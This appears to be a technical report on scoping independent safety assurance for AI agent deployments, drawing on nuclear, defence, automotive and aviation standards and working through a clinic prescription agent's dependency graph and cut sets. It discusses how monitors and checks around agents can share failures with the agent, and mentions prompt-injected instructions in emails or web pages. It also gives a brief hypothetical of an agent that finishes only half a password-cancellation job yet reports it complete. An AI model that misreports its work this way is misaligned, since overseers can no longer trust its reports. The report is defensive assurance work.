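# Deciding Which Components of an AI Deployment Need Independent Safety Assurance

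## What it means to decide which components need safety assurance

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm, and arguing from that evidence to a decision about whether to use it. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. An AI system in use raises the same problem with less familiar parts: a model that generates text or decisions, the tools it operates, its accounts and permissions, the data it reads, and the ordinary software that connects them. There isn't time to examine all of these with equal rigour, so someone has to decide which parts get close scrutiny from outsiders and which get routine testing, and be able to defend the choice.

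One way to decide which components need safety assurance is to trace dependencies. An assessor starts with the harms the system could cause and works backwards to every part that could trigger one or that people rely on to stop one.

### What an AI deployment consists of

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives a working definition of an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them, and some run with little or no human oversight. According to CAISI, an agent may interact with web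 services, older computer systems, machinery, login mechanisms, other agents, and people who are not its users.

In this report, a *deployment* is a model in one setting of use, together with everything it runs on, reads from and acts through, and everything that checks it. The same model used in two hospitals is two deployments. A *component* is any part of a deployment that can fail or be changed separately: a model, a tool, a permission, an interface, a data feed, a store of configuration settings, or a human check. A human check is included because it can also fail, for example when a tired reviewer approves everything.

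Testing only the model leaves most of the deployment untested. Suppose an AI office assistant is told to clear out old test records, and the model produces the correct command. But a configuration file that someone edited last week points "test" at the live customer database, so the command deletes live records. Even thorough testing of the model would not have checked that file.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in critical software, argue that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, because the hazards are in the surroundings. They cite aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The company and national AI safety frameworks they had examined relied on weak tests of the model and on adjusting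 the model when it did badly. None mentioned putting a strongly checked component around the model to compensate.

Better training does not remove the need for those other parts. The National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), concluded that machine-learned components have significant error rates, partly because they sense their environment incompletely and partly because they are statistical by nature. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Most of the report's evidence comes from computer vision, but the problem is general because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. If a component will keep making some errors, other components have to catch them, and safety then depends on those other components.

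Model testing is still useful, because a developer who sells a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it and cannot analyse the hazards of settings that do not exist yet. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and assign the analysis to whoever builds the application. They compare general good practice in software to the quality of the metal in a machine part. Every buyer wants good metal but also has to ask what the part does in the machine.

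### The terms

Seven terms do most of the work in an analysis of this kind.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions | A pan of oil heating on an unattended stove |
| Initiating event | The first failure or action in a sequence that ends in harm unless something stops it | The stove's thermostat sticks and the oil keeps getting hotter |
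| Safeguard | A component that people rely on to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm | A smoke alarm |
| Support component | A component that a safeguard needs in order to work | The alarm's battery |
| Spurious action | An action with no valid demand behind it, including a safeguard that triggers wrongly | A sprinkler that soaks a room where nothing is burning |
| Dependency | A relation in which one component's correct working relies on another's | A cordless phone that goes dead when its base station loses power |
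| Common-cause failure | The failure of two or more components from one shared cause | A flooded cellar that ruins both the fuse box and the backup generator |

Much of this vocabulary is close to that of nuclear engineers, for whom the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a glossary. According to one of its notes, a component has failed as soon as it becomes unable to do its job, whether or not it is needed then. An alarm battery that dies in March has failed in March, even if the fire comes in November. Such a failure doesn't show during normal operation, only in a test or a real emergency. An assessor therefore cannot find a safeguard's weak support components by watching the system work, and has to trace them deliberately.

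The IAEA includes design flaws, manufacturing flaws, maintenance mistakes, overloaded signals, and failures that cascade from elsewhere among the common causes of failure. Engineers often respond by building a second version of a component separately and comparing the two. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this raises reliability overall, but they warn that the gain is hard to quantify and that an assessor may not simply assume the two versions will fail independently.

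A safeguard can also depend on the same kind of component that it guards against. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather. Such a system needs a detector that can tell when the car has left those conditions, so that the system does not operate outside them. If the detector uses machine-learned vision to look for fog, it will make errors of its own.

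### Three questions to ask of every component

With these terms the assessor can put the same short test to each part of a deployment:

1. Can its failure start a harmful event?
2. Does a safeguard rely on it?
3. Can it do harm by acting without a valid demand?

A yes to any of these questions makes the component a candidate for independent assurance. If all the answers are no, a competent software team's ordinary testing is probably enough. The questions concern what a component *can* do. How likely it is to do so matters later, when ranking the candidates, but an assessor who considers likelihood at the start will rule out components based on a guess.

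American nuclear regulation has close parallels to all three. Its maintenance rules, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarised (NRC (1997)), extend to ordinary equipment whose failure could disable a safety system. NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness* lists reducing "unnecessary actuations" of safety systems among the rules' aims.

A safeguard can introduce new hazards, including spurious action, which people tend to forget because safeguards look purely beneficial. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when engineers add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must then analyse the new hazards that come with that system's failure. The same applies to a filter, a monitor or an automatic shutdown in an AI deployment, so each new safeguard must itself be assessed from the beginning.

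A single component can need safety assurance for three separate reasons. For example, a water company might use an AI agent to schedule its pumps and an identity service to issue login credentials for the whole site. If the service gives the agent an engineer's credentials by mistake, a routine scheduling command can open a valve that the agent should never reach and flood a street. If the service goes down, a separate monitor that watches water pressure stops working, because it needs a login from the same service to read the pressure log. And if the service wrongly detects an intruder and cancels every credential on the site, the pumps stop taking commands and the human operators cannot get in either.

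A single fault could be the common cause of two of these at once. A corrupted table of accounts, for example, might grant the agent too much access, which is an initiating event, and also lock out the monitor, which is the safeguard against it. A diagram of only the agent and the monitor would show them as separate. The link appears only if the diagram also includes the identity service, which is ordinary software that few people would think of as part of "the AI".

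An assessor who decides that a component needs safety assurance should be able to name the harm, the steps that lead to it from the component, and the safeguards along the way. It is not enough that the component might affect something, because in connected software that could be said of every component.

### What "independent" adds

Independent assurance is justified confidence that a component is safe, provided by people who did not build it and do not answer to those who did. It requires three kinds of separation, and an organisation can easily have one without the others.

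Independent assurance first requires people other than the builders, because builders test for the failures they thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance work, and a newcomer who does not share the builders' view of the system has some protection against both.

A separate reporting line protects the reviewer's findings. If the reviewer's manager has promised a launch date, the reviewer may see a problem and still have trouble getting anyone to delay the launch. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish technical from organisational independence, and note that the degree required depends on how critical the system is.

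Separate evidence is the least obvious of the three, and for machine learning it may matter most. The National Academies give the standard advice that the team verifying a system be separate from the teams that write its requirements and build it. They also want the verifiers to draw up their own data requirements and collect their own test data, because a learned component has training examples in place of a written specification. If the builders' data contains no pictures taken at night, a reviewer who tests on a portion of that data will not test the component on any, and it will score well. The National Academies also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, and treat good agreement among them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. That seems right, though teams with the same training and habits can all leave out the same requirement.

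Independence of people differs from independence of equipment, and using the same word for both causes confusion. The IAEA defines equipment as independent when neither the operation or failure of other equipment, nor the effects of the initiating event it is meant to handle, can stop it from working. A fire alarm whose only cable runs above the stove fails the second condition, because a stove fire could destroy the cable. An outside auditor with no ties to anyone may examine a monitor that depends entirely on the system it monitors, and a large part of the auditor's job is to discover that dependence.

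### The cost of scoping too narrowly or too widely

Assurance takes money and skilled people, so the list of candidates has to stop somewhere, but it can stop too early. Bloomfield and Rushby describe drawing the boundary around the equipment, or in AI around "the algorithm", as a cause of failure in complex systems. Such a boundary leaves out people and organisations, and it can also leave out infrastructure such as the channel that distributes software updates.

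They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that software met its safety requirements. The accidents happened because somebody had missed a hazard or had not written an adequate requirement to cover it. Their example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a piece of flight-control software. Nobody had properly dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. They offer the claim as a summary of long experience in the field, and a reader might want a count of cases. If it is even roughly true, more rigorous testing of the components already on the list would have prevented few of these accidents, because the problem was something missing from the list.

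Scale makes it more likely that an AI component needing assurance will be missed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a minor risk in one deployment can become intolerable when thousands of organisations run copies. An assessor who looks at only one site may therefore exempt a component that matters a great deal across all of them.

The opposite error has a well-documented history in nuclear power, where certain parts need "special treatment", meaning testing, documentation, staff qualifications and independent oversight beyond normal industrial practice. NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) describes what happened at the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant. In 1997 the NRC let the operator relax quality assurance for parts of low safety significance. The operator gained less than it had hoped, because each replacement part still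 had to satisfy other special rules, such as those on earthquakes and harsh environments. It asked for a broader exemption in 1999 and received it in 2001. The NRC then opened a similar option to other reactors, so that operators and regulators could concentrate on the parts that contribute significantly to safety. The resulting regulation, as published in the eCFR, has one class for "safety-related" parts that matter little and another for "nonsafety-related" parts that matter a lot, so its drafters expected both mistakes.

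This history is strong evidence of the burden. The NRC reasonably expected the freed effort to improve safety, since an inspector who spends a week on an unimportant valve can't spend that week on anything else.

Left to itself, an organisation will correct a scope that is too wide much faster than one that is too narrow. People notice the extra spending and complain, whereas a wrongly omitted component may go unnoticed until it causes an accident, which can take years. A sensible compromise is to ask the three questions about every component, which takes little effort, and to reserve detailed examination for those whose failure would do the most harm. The IAEA calls matching the strictness of controls to likelihood and consequence in this way a "graded approach".

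### A worked example, and the kinds of evidence

The worked example is a clinic's AI agent that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. It has access to patient records and a link to the pharmacy, and a mistake can hurt someone. It has few enough components to list in full.

A worked example can show that an assessor can carry out the method and that it finds components a test of the model would miss, but not how often those components cause harm. Codified safety practice, from nuclear power and elsewhere, records what industries with long experience settled on, mostly for hardware. Hazard analyses of AI deployments identify only paths to harm that somebody could imagine. Evidence for the underlying assumptions, such as whether two copies of a program fail together, has to come from failure data and experiments.

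Accident investigations, including several into incidents with AI agents in 2026, are valuable because they cover real events, but they are a biased sample because nobody investigates an overlooked component that has not failed yet. Studies of permissions measure how much agents are able to do, not how much harm they cause. Laws and published reviews show which components outsiders have examined.

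## How safety standards classify components

Engineers in several industries have had to rank components by how much harm their failure could do, and regulators and trade bodies have published the methods as standards. These standards are good evidence of what experienced people agreed on, usually after long debate. They are weaker evidence that the methods prevent accidents, because no industry runs a matched set of plants or aircraft without the methods to compare accident rates.

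Nuclear power has an unusually explicit method for classifying components. Designers have ranked reactor equipment since the earliest plants, mostly from experience with particular designs. The IAEA's *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), usually called SSG-30, was the agency's first guide to explain how to derive the ranking from the basic aim of protecting people and the environment from radiation.

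### Ranking functions before components

Under SSG-30, designers identify what a plant must do before they consider its equipment. A reactor has three main safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat, and containing radioactive material. Designers list every action these functions depend on in every plant condition, including normal operation. The IAEA also wants them to consider the monitoring that keeps plant staff and emergency services informed.

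They then rank each function by how severe the consequences would be if it failed, how often it is needed, and whether it brings the plant to a "controlled" state or a "safe" one.

The severity of a function's failure has three levels. It is high if the failure could, at worst, release more radioactive material than the regulator accepts for a design basis accident, which is an accident the designers had to plan for. It is medium if the release could exceed the limits for upsets that operators expect during the plant's life. It is low if workers could receive doses above their authorised limits. Severity can also be high if the failure could push key physical values past their limits for accidents, or medium if it could push them past their limits for upsets.

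To judge severity, designers assume that the function does nothing when needed. For expected upsets, they also assume that every other *independent* function works properly and on time, because otherwise too many functions would get the top rank. Two software checks in an AI deployment that call the same model are not independent, so an assessor cannot rank one by assuming that the other will work.

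Frequency means how often the triggering event happens, not how often the component breaks. The IAEA follows the principle that the worst events should also be the rarest. Equipment for limiting a severe accident may have less stringent design rules than equipment for a design basis accident, because severe accidents are less frequent. That reasoning may justify little relaxation of the rules in an AI deployment, where a filter in front of a busy agent could be needed against a real threat many times a day.

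A function that reaches a controlled state acts quickly to cut the immediate danger, for example by shutting down the reactor. Functions that reach a safe state act later and over a longer period, for example by lowering the pressure and connecting a system that removes leftover heat. For an AI agent that is deleting files by mistake, cutting off its access would correspond to reaching the controlled state, and restoring the files from a backup would correspond to reaching the safe state.

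These rankings combine into three categories, of which category 1 is the most important.

| What the function does | High severity if it fails | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a controlled state after an expected upset or a design basis accident | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reaches and maintains a safe state | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits the consequences of conditions beyond the design basis accidents | 2 or 3 | No category | No category |

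A few functions are assigned a category by name. Emergency monitoring belongs in at least category 3, as do functions that correct small deviations early so that the reactor's automatic shutdown is needed less often.

After categorizing the functions, designers give each component the class that matches the category of the function it serves, then adjust the class if needed. They may lower it for a component that isn't needed until some hours after an accident begins, provided they can show that the component will be reliable enough. For example, they could show that staff would have time to repair it or use something else. A safeguard on a fast AI agent will seldom qualify, since the agent may finish a harmful task before anyone has read the alert.

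Some equipment protects the plant without taking any action. The IAEA calls such equipment "design provisions", and its examples include the shell of the reactor vessel, radiation shielding, high-quality piping, and concrete walls between components. Designers classify these items directly by the consequences of their failure, without first ranking their functions. No separate safety system could make up for a failure of the vessel shell, so the shell has to be good enough to make failure extremely unlikely.

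Software also has design provisions, such as denying a database account permission to delete records. That limit has no visible effect in daily use, and a test of the agent's behaviour would exercise it only if the agent tried to delete something. An assessor can still classify the limit by what would happen if it were missing.

The class determines which engineering rules apply. Some rules cover whole systems, such as requirements that a system survive any single failure or that duplicate equipment be independent. Others cover single parts, such as a requirement to prove that a pump will withstand an earthquake. The operator has to justify which rules it applies to each class.

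Under SSG-30, designers also verify the classes by assuming particular failures and working out the consequences. They compare the result with a probabilistic assessment, which can supply numerical measures of a component's importance, and if the two disagree, they have to find out why. They repeat the classification as the design develops and keep the record with the plant's configuration records, because a later change can alter a component's class. AI deployments can change faster than power plants. A deployment may get a new model, a new tool and edited instructions within a month, and any of these could make the existing classes wrong.

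SSG-30 dates from 2014 but was still current at the end of 2025. *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards* (2025), a list of IAEA drafts in progress from the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, includes no revision of it. The IAEA is revising the general design requirements above SSG-30, but its plan for that work, *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), still lists the 2014 guide and doesn't mention a replacement.

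### Four rules that carry over to software

Four of SSG-30's rules about connected equipment apply to software with little change, although much of the guide makes sense only for reactors. The water company from the earlier example, with its pump-scheduling agent, pressure monitor and identity service, can illustrate the four rules.

Requirement 27 of the IAEA's design requirements, in the 2012 wording reproduced in SSG-30, bases a support system's class on the equipment it supports. The pressure monitor needs a login from the identity service, so if the monitor belongs to class 1, the identity service starts in class 1 too. The company might then argue for a lower class by showing that the monitor can run for two days on a stored login and that staff can repair the identity service within that time. The ongoing revision of the requirements probably won't remove this rule, because the IAEA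 expects to keep Requirements 1 to 42 and leave them mostly neutral between reactor technologies.

A component with several functions takes the class of its most important function. Suppose the water company uses one language model both to draft letters to customers and to screen valve commands for mistakes. The model belongs in the class for screening valve commands. Any update to it then needs the scrutiny that class requires, even an update meant only to improve the letters.

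Other components contribute to no safety function but can still disturb one. The IAEA wants designers to classify these too, unless the design rules out the disturbance. At the water company, a program that records usage statistics isn't part of the safety system, but it might fill a shared disk and stop the pressure monitor from storing its readings.

The fourth rule is that when components of different classes are linked, a device must stop faults in the lower-class component from reaching the higher-class one, and that device belongs to the higher class. The IAEA's examples are an automatic valve and an optical isolator, which passes a signal as light so that an electrical fault cannot cross. The water company could use a small gateway program between the agent and the valve controls to limit the agent to certain pumps and a certain range of flow rates. The gateway would then need the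 same assurance as the valve controls, which would be easy to overlook because the program might be only a few hundred lines long.

Isolation also keeps the scheme practical, because the assessor can stop raising classes along a connection at a sound isolator. Without isolation, the rules on support and disturbance would raise classes along every connection until most of the deployment was in class 1.

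Isolation is much harder when ordinary language crosses the link. A gateway can easily check that a flow rate is a number between two limits, but it is harder to check whether a paragraph in a maintenance report contains an instruction that a language model will follow. If an assessor cannot find a trustworthy isolator, it is prudent to treat both sides of the link as one component of the higher class.

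### Digital systems that act when they should not

The IAEA's severity levels are based on what happens when a function fails to respond. A digital system can also do harm by acting unprompted, and US regulators have worked out in more detail how to review that. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (Revision 9, 2024) guides NRC staff in reviewing digital control systems for reactors. It concerns common-cause failures from hidden design defects, such as a programming error present in every copy of a supposedly redundant system.

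A defect of that kind can stop a safety function from working. It can also make the system act without cause, which the NRC calls spurious operation. NRC staff assume that a loss of function coincides with an accident, an expected upset or normal running, but they treat a spurious operation as an initiating event in its own right, with no other accident under way. The applicant therefore has to work out what state the plant would end up in if the system acted without cause during normal running. If nothing prevents or offsets the spurious operation, its consequences normally have to stay within the limits in the plant's safety analysis.

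Spurious operation is usually easy to notice because instruments show that the equipment is running. But a defect can have no effect until a particular combination of signals arrives, so passing a start-up test doesn't rule one out.

A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. The NRC describes an emergency cooling system in which only one part starts, but the display shows that everything did. Operators may take longer to understand and correct this than if no start signal had gone out. AI agents can easily produce the same situation. An agent that cancels half of a list of stolen passwords and reports the job finished leaves the security team worse off than one that stops with an error message.

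The NRC sorts equipment into three ranks of safety significance. Equipment in the highest rank always needs a detailed assessment of common-cause failure. Equipment in the lowest rank can avoid one only if the applicant shows that it has no connection to anything more important to safety. The applicant must also analyse the effects of its failure, including spurious operation, and show that the failure could not disturb a safety function or leave the plant in a condition that staff could not reasonably handle.

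When systems are interconnected, reviewers assess them all with the methods suited to the most important one. If the signal that shuts down a reactor must pass through ordinary control equipment to reach its final switch, everything on that path goes into the top rank. An AI deployment may well contain such a path, for example if a human operator's "stop" button sends its message through the same software that runs the agent.

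The NRC does allow some safety-related components to be assessed less rigorously than others. It compares the reactor's shutdown system with the chiller that cools the control room. The chiller is officially safety-related, since people and equipment there need a tolerable temperature. But it can get a less rigorous assessment because staff have procedures and other means of controlling the temperature, and can shut the plant down if those fail. This example is a reason not to apply Requirement 27 mechanically, since the importance of a support component depends partly on the available alternatives and how quickly someone can switch to them.

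An applicant may dismiss a common-cause failure based on tests alone only if those tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program's logic, and every change between operating modes. The NRC accepts that few digital systems are simple enough for this. A language model is far from simple enough, because it accepts any text as input.

An applicant can instead rely on diversity, which means building parts of the system differently enough that one defect will not disable them all. The diverse parts must not share power supplies, memory, other resources, or engineering and maintenance tools if a failure in what they share could disable the safety function. Two AI monitors from different companies would not qualify if one faulty update tool could disable both. Experiments and operating data are needed to determine how often separately built programs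 fail together.

### The dispute over regulatory authority

Burzynski (2020) disputed that the NRC had grounds to ask for all this. In *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-00350*, a response to a draft of the previous revision, he wrote that the guidance on spurious operation of equipment with no official safety role lacked "a clear, integrated, and coherent regulatory basis".

The NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* contains his full argument and the staff's replies. He accepted that the engineering standard behind the draft was relevant where ordinary equipment can directly operate safety equipment, but thought the staff were stretching it to cover equipment with no direct connection. He added that the Commission's 1993 instructions on digital failures did not explicitly cover multiple spurious operations, although people already knew then that digital systems would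 run ordinary plant equipment.

The staff conceded that they had not stated the basis clearly and revised the text, but they rejected the challenge itself. They replied that spurious operation is one possible result of a common-cause failure, and that the 1993 instructions cover such failures and their effects.

Burzynski, whom the NRC lists under the company SunPort, was a single commenter, and not everyone in the industry agreed with him. Ken Scarola, of Nuclear Automation Engineering, pointed out that a defect in a shared block of software would affect every function that uses the block. He saw no technical reason to analyse the spurious operation of only one function at a time. The staff agreed with him and also restored a passage on partial operation that he had noted was missing from the draft.

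Burzynski's objection concerned legal authority, so it is not evidence that spurious operation is rare or harmless. In the current revision, the NRC keeps its position and tells reviewers to look first at ordinary equipment connected to safety equipment, then at connected equipment that can affect the nuclear reaction. Outside assessors of AI deployments could face the same dispute. A supplier may say that the contract covers the safeguards and not the calendar tool, even though that tool can start a job overnight. It is better to settle the assessor's authority over such components before the work begins.

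### How much control the software has

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) classifies software by the severity of a mishap and the degree of control the software has. For hardware, engineers usually combine severity with probability, but the department considers it very hard to determine the probability that a single software function will fail, and does not accept historical data as a basis for it.

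Severity runs from "catastrophic", which includes any death, through "critical" and "marginal" to "negligible", which covers injuries too slight to cause a lost workday. Financial loss and environmental damage also count toward severity. Control and severity together determine a level from 1 to 5, where level 1 requires the most rigorous work.

| The software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
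|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it controls hazardous equipment, and nobody and nothing can step in to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: it controls such equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete its commands, and independent protections exist for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
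| Influential: it supplies safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Level 2 omits the code analysis, and level 3 also omits the analysis of the detailed design. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Level 5 requires no further safety work once the software has been found to have no safety impact.

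Suppose the water company's agent could open a valve and cause a fatal flood. If nothing can intervene in time, the agent is autonomous and belongs at level 1. Adding an independent device that can detect the mistake and close the valve makes the agent semi-autonomous, but it stays at level 1 because the possible harm is catastrophic. To move the agent to level 2, the company would have to remove its ability to complete the command alone and provide independent protections for each hazard. Even an agent that only supplies background information would still be at level 3.

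A learned model fits badly at level 1 because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which nobody can check line by line for errors as they would a program. Developers can still analyse the ordinary code around the model. The company's more practical option is to redesign the deployment so that the model has less control and a simple program, which people can analyse, makes the final decision. The alternative is to try to invent a substitute for code analysis.

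The control categories are also easy to misjudge. An operator who approves 300 commands in a shift without reading them isn't providing a real second step, and an honest assessor would class the agent as though the operator were absent. Permissions also change over time. If someone lets an advisory agent carry out its own advice, the agent can move up two or three rows in the table without any change to the model.

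### Keeping critical and ordinary software apart

Vehicles and aircraft run critical and ordinary software on the same computers, so their engineers have had to decide what counts as adequate separation. The standards they use address the problem that the IAEA solves with isolating devices.

The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018). It has four integrity levels, from A up to D, and below them a category for software that needs only normal quality management. When software of different levels forms part of one element, the developers must build all of it to the highest level unless they can demonstrate "freedom from interference", which means that a failure in one part cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement. They consider whether a program could take up too much processor time, overwrite another program's memory, or lose, delay or corrupt messages.

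Aircraft developers follow DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers can separate software of different levels into partitions, so that a program in one partition cannot alter another's code or data, or use processor time outside its share. As with the IAEA's isolator rule, the software that enforces the partitions must meet at least the level of the most critical program inside them.

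ISO 26262 treats independence as a stronger requirement than freedom from interference. Freedom from interference means that a failure in one program does not spread to another. Developers who claim independence must also rule out common causes that can make even well-separated programs fail together, such as a faulty sensor they both rely on. In an AI deployment, the common cause could be a shared model. An agent and its monitor may run on separate machines under separate accounts but still misread a document in the same way because both send it to the same model.

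Partitioning has a more basic limit when the ordinary program is an AI agent. It prevents damage through shared memory or processor time, but an agent with a valid login can also cause damage by sending a well-formed request that is wrong. The partition will let that request through because it is a permitted message. Partitioning is still worth having, but the assessor also needs to know what the permitted messages can do.

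### How independent the assessor must be

The classes above mostly determine how people build and test a component. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, also ties the assessor's independence to the required safety level. The 2010 edition has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each higher level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be about ten times lower.

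At SIL 1, an independent person may carry out the assessment, meaning someone who took no part in the work under review and has no direct responsibility for it. SIL 2 requires at least an independent person or an independent department, depending on circumstances. SIL 3 requires at least an independent department or a separate organisation, and SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. Where the standard offers a choice, the more independent option is appropriate if the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is unusually complex, or the technology is new. Most deployments of AI agents would meet at least one of these conditions, so by this logic a component at SIL 2 or SIL 3 would already need the more independent option.

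A large company can use an internal unit as the "separate organisation" if that unit has its own management and resources, apart from those responsible for the development. This may satisfy IEC 61508 at its highest level but still fall short of full independence if both units answer to the same chief executive. The graded scale is worth borrowing for AI, though assessors would do well to also ask who can overrule the internal unit.

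### What codified practice cannot show

All of these standards set stricter requirements where failure could have worse consequences. Those that deal with mixed criticality also require proof of separation before a component held to weaker requirements may sit beside one held to stricter requirements. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standards are related and the industries did not all arrive at these ideas independently. ISO 26262, for instance, adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles.

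Safety standards also record negotiated positions. In its long-term plan for them, IAEA (2025) describes the standards as reflecting an international consensus on what a high level of safety is, and consensus takes time. IAEA (2012) needed a 69-page table to list the comments on a draft of SSG-30 and its replies. In one comment, Japan asked the agency to state clearly in the guide's scope how classification dealt with external hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis, in light of the 2011 Fukushima accident. The published scope doesn't mention external hazards, although barriers against them appear later among the design provisions. In a note at the front, the IAEA's secretariat explains that the guide reflects experience up to 2010 and leaves the lessons of Fukushima to a future revision. More than a decade later, that revision was still not on the list of drafts.

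Classification requires judgement at almost every step. Under SSG-30, the final class of a component may depend on "engineering judgement", and the IAEA recommends that expert groups include people who operate the plant as well as specialists in design and risk. In nuclear power, these people can draw on decades of operation, but nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. The IAEA wants a new topic to reach "a certain level of maturity" before work on a safety guide begins, and prefers less formal reports until then. By that test, a detailed official classification scheme for AI agents would be premature, and for now the nuclear scheme is more useful for suggesting what to ask about a component than for deciding its class.

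The IAEA leaves the security side of classification, including deliberate attack, out of SSG-30 and covers it in separate publications. That division is workable for a reactor's pipes, but it leaves a large gap when the method is applied to an AI agent. The agent reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote, and a malicious instruction can produce the same harmful action as an honest mistake. An assessor who borrows the nuclear method therefore has to add attackers to the list of triggering events.

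The most serious difficulty is listing the functions, because the rest of SSG-30 depends on that list. Making one takes effort even for reactors, and the IAEA's method has a companion publication that concentrates on how to capture every item that needs a class. The task is harder for unfamiliar designs. The IAEA says that requirements developed for water-cooled reactors may be hard to apply to reactors with other coolants and fuels, which is one reason for the current revision. Yet all of these reactors have the same few purposes, while a general-purpose agent does whatever its users ask, and they will ask for things its designers never listed.

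An assessor can partly avoid the problem by classifying the agent as the IAEA classifies design provisions, directly by the consequences of failure. The assessor would set aside the agent's intended functions and ask what is the worst it could do with the access it has. Although the possible requests are endless, the agent can reach only a finite number of accounts, tools and connections, and a patient assessor can trace them.

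## A dependency analysis worked through on one AI deployment

This example uses an imaginary chain of clinics that share one deployment of an AI agent. The agent renews repeat prescriptions, processing a million orders a year. All the figures are invented and are not estimates for a real system. They are round so that a reader can check them by hand.

When a patient asks for a renewal, a language model reads the request and the patient's record and drafts an order. An order-entry tool holds the draft for two checks. An ordinary program compares the dose with the record and with a list of limits, and a second language model screens the order for anything odd. If both checks pass the draft, the tool writes it into the pharmacy's queue and the pharmacy fills it. A pharmacist sees only the orders that at least one check flags, and she decides what to do with them.

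The deployment also has four background parts that a diagram in a sales brochure would probably omit: a feed that copies patient records from hospital systems, an identity service that issues logins and permissions, a configuration store, and logs.

### The harms and the graph

The assessor starts with the harms, limited to two in this example. The pharmacy may fill a wrong order, or a patient may go without a medicine they need. A real clinic would also include leaked medical records and trace that harm the same way.

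The next step is to draw the dependency graph, in which each point is a component and each arrow runs from a component to something it relies on. This table gives the same information in words.

| Component | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Drafts orders | Record feed, configuration store, identity service |
| Record feed | Copies patient records | Hospital systems, identity service |
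| Order-entry tool | Holds drafts, then writes orders to the pharmacy | Both checks, pharmacist, configuration store, identity service, logs |
| Dose checker | Compares the dose with the record and the limits | Record feed, configuration store, identity service |
| Screening model | Looks for anything odd in a draft | Record feed, configuration store, identity service |
| Pharmacist | Decides on flagged orders | Both checks, record feed, identity service |
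| Identity service | Issues logins and permissions | Nothing else listed here |
| Configuration store | Holds dose limits, drug codes, both models' instructions and the screening threshold | Identity service |
| Logs | Record every step | Identity service |

The order-entry tool relies on the logs because its designers made it unable to write any order that it cannot log. The language model, both checks and the pharmacist rely on the record feed. So if a record is wrong, flagging the order for the pharmacist may not help much, because she sees the same wrong record.

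Reactor engineers have a way to catch components that a graph has left out. In its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, tells analysts to assign every labelled component in a system to at least one function, and to create a function for any component left over. The clinic could do the same with its list of servers and accounts. If an account fits nowhere in the table, either it is useless and someone should delete it, or it does something that nobody has written down.

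The identity service raises a boundary problem because it also serves the payroll office and the car park. Under NEI's approach, a part shared with a neighbouring system stays unclassified and keeps its current level of care until somebody has analysed that system.

### Tracing back to the smallest sets of failures

The assessor works backwards from "the pharmacy fills a wrong order" and asks what must have happened just before. The order-entry tool must have written a wrong order, either by garbling a correct draft or by passing on a wrong one. A wrong draft can get through if both checks miss it, if a check flags it and the pharmacist approves it anyway, or if it never went to the checks. The assessor keeps going until each branch ends in the failure of a particular component.

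Engineers draw the result as a fault tree, which joins failures with "and" where all of them must happen and with "or" where any one is enough. The dependency graph lacks that distinction, so it shows that the order-entry tool relies on both checks but not that either check can stop an order by itself.

A cut set is any set of failures that together are sufficient for the harm. It is minimal if removing any one failure would prevent the harm. A wrong record plus a broken log server might be a cut set, for example, but it isn't minimal if the wrong record is enough without the broken server. The clinic has six minimal cut sets for a wrong order:

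1. A wrong record misleads the language model and gets past both checks.
2. The order-entry tool changes a correct order after the checks have passed it.
3. The language model makes an error, and a fault in the configuration store blinds both checks.
4. The language model makes an error, and the two checks miss it for separate reasons.
5. The language model makes an error, a check flags it, and the pharmacist approves it by mistake.
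6. The language model makes an error, and the identity service has wrongly given it permission to write to the pharmacy directly, so the draft skips the checks.

Two of these sets have a single member, and the language model does not malfunction in either. In one it correctly follows a record that is wrong, and in the other it drafts a good order. Testing the model would not have revealed either failure.

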